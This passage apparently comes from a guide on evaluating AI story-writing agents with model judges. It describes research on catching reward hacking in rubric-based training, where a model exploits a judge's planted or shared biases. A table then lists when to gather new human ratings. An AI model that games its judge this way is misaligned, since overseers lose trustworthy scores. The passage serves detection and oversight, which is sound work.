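Researchers have also tried to catch exploitation during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger judge from another model family re-grade the model's answers every 20 training steps, and measures how many criteria the training judge accepted but the stronger one rejected. If that number grows, there is good reason to stop and investigate. If it doesn't, the model may still be exploiting the training judge, because judges often make the same mistakes, as Rao and Callison-Burch found. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based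 Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known biases in a judge to see when a model began to exploit them. They then explored whether an AI agent could find that moment from the training logs alone.

### When to collect new human ratings

Some changes should prompt new ratings straight away:

| What the evaluator notices | Which stories people should rate |
|---|---|
| A new agent version or a new kind of assignment | Stories by the old and new agents on the same premises |
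| A jump in the pass rate with no known cause | A random sample from before and after the jump |
| Nearly every score close to 1 | A random sample, plus the lowest-scoring stories |
| More changed verdicts than usual on the old labelled stories | Recent stories on which the old and new verdicts differ, plus a random sample |
| A final pass rate far above the first-try rate | Stories that passed only after a rejection |
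| A rising training score that a second judge doesn't confirm | Recent stories that the training judge passed |

The evaluator should also have people rate a small random sample at regular intervals, since some failures give no warning. With the original invented agent and a mark of 0.5, about 39 stories in a sample of 50 passed ones should be clear. If the judge and agent haven't changed, 32 or fewer would be clear only about one time in 40. With the cheaper agent, about 18 would be. The sample should include some failed stories too, because passed stories can't show whether the judge has started rejecting good ones.
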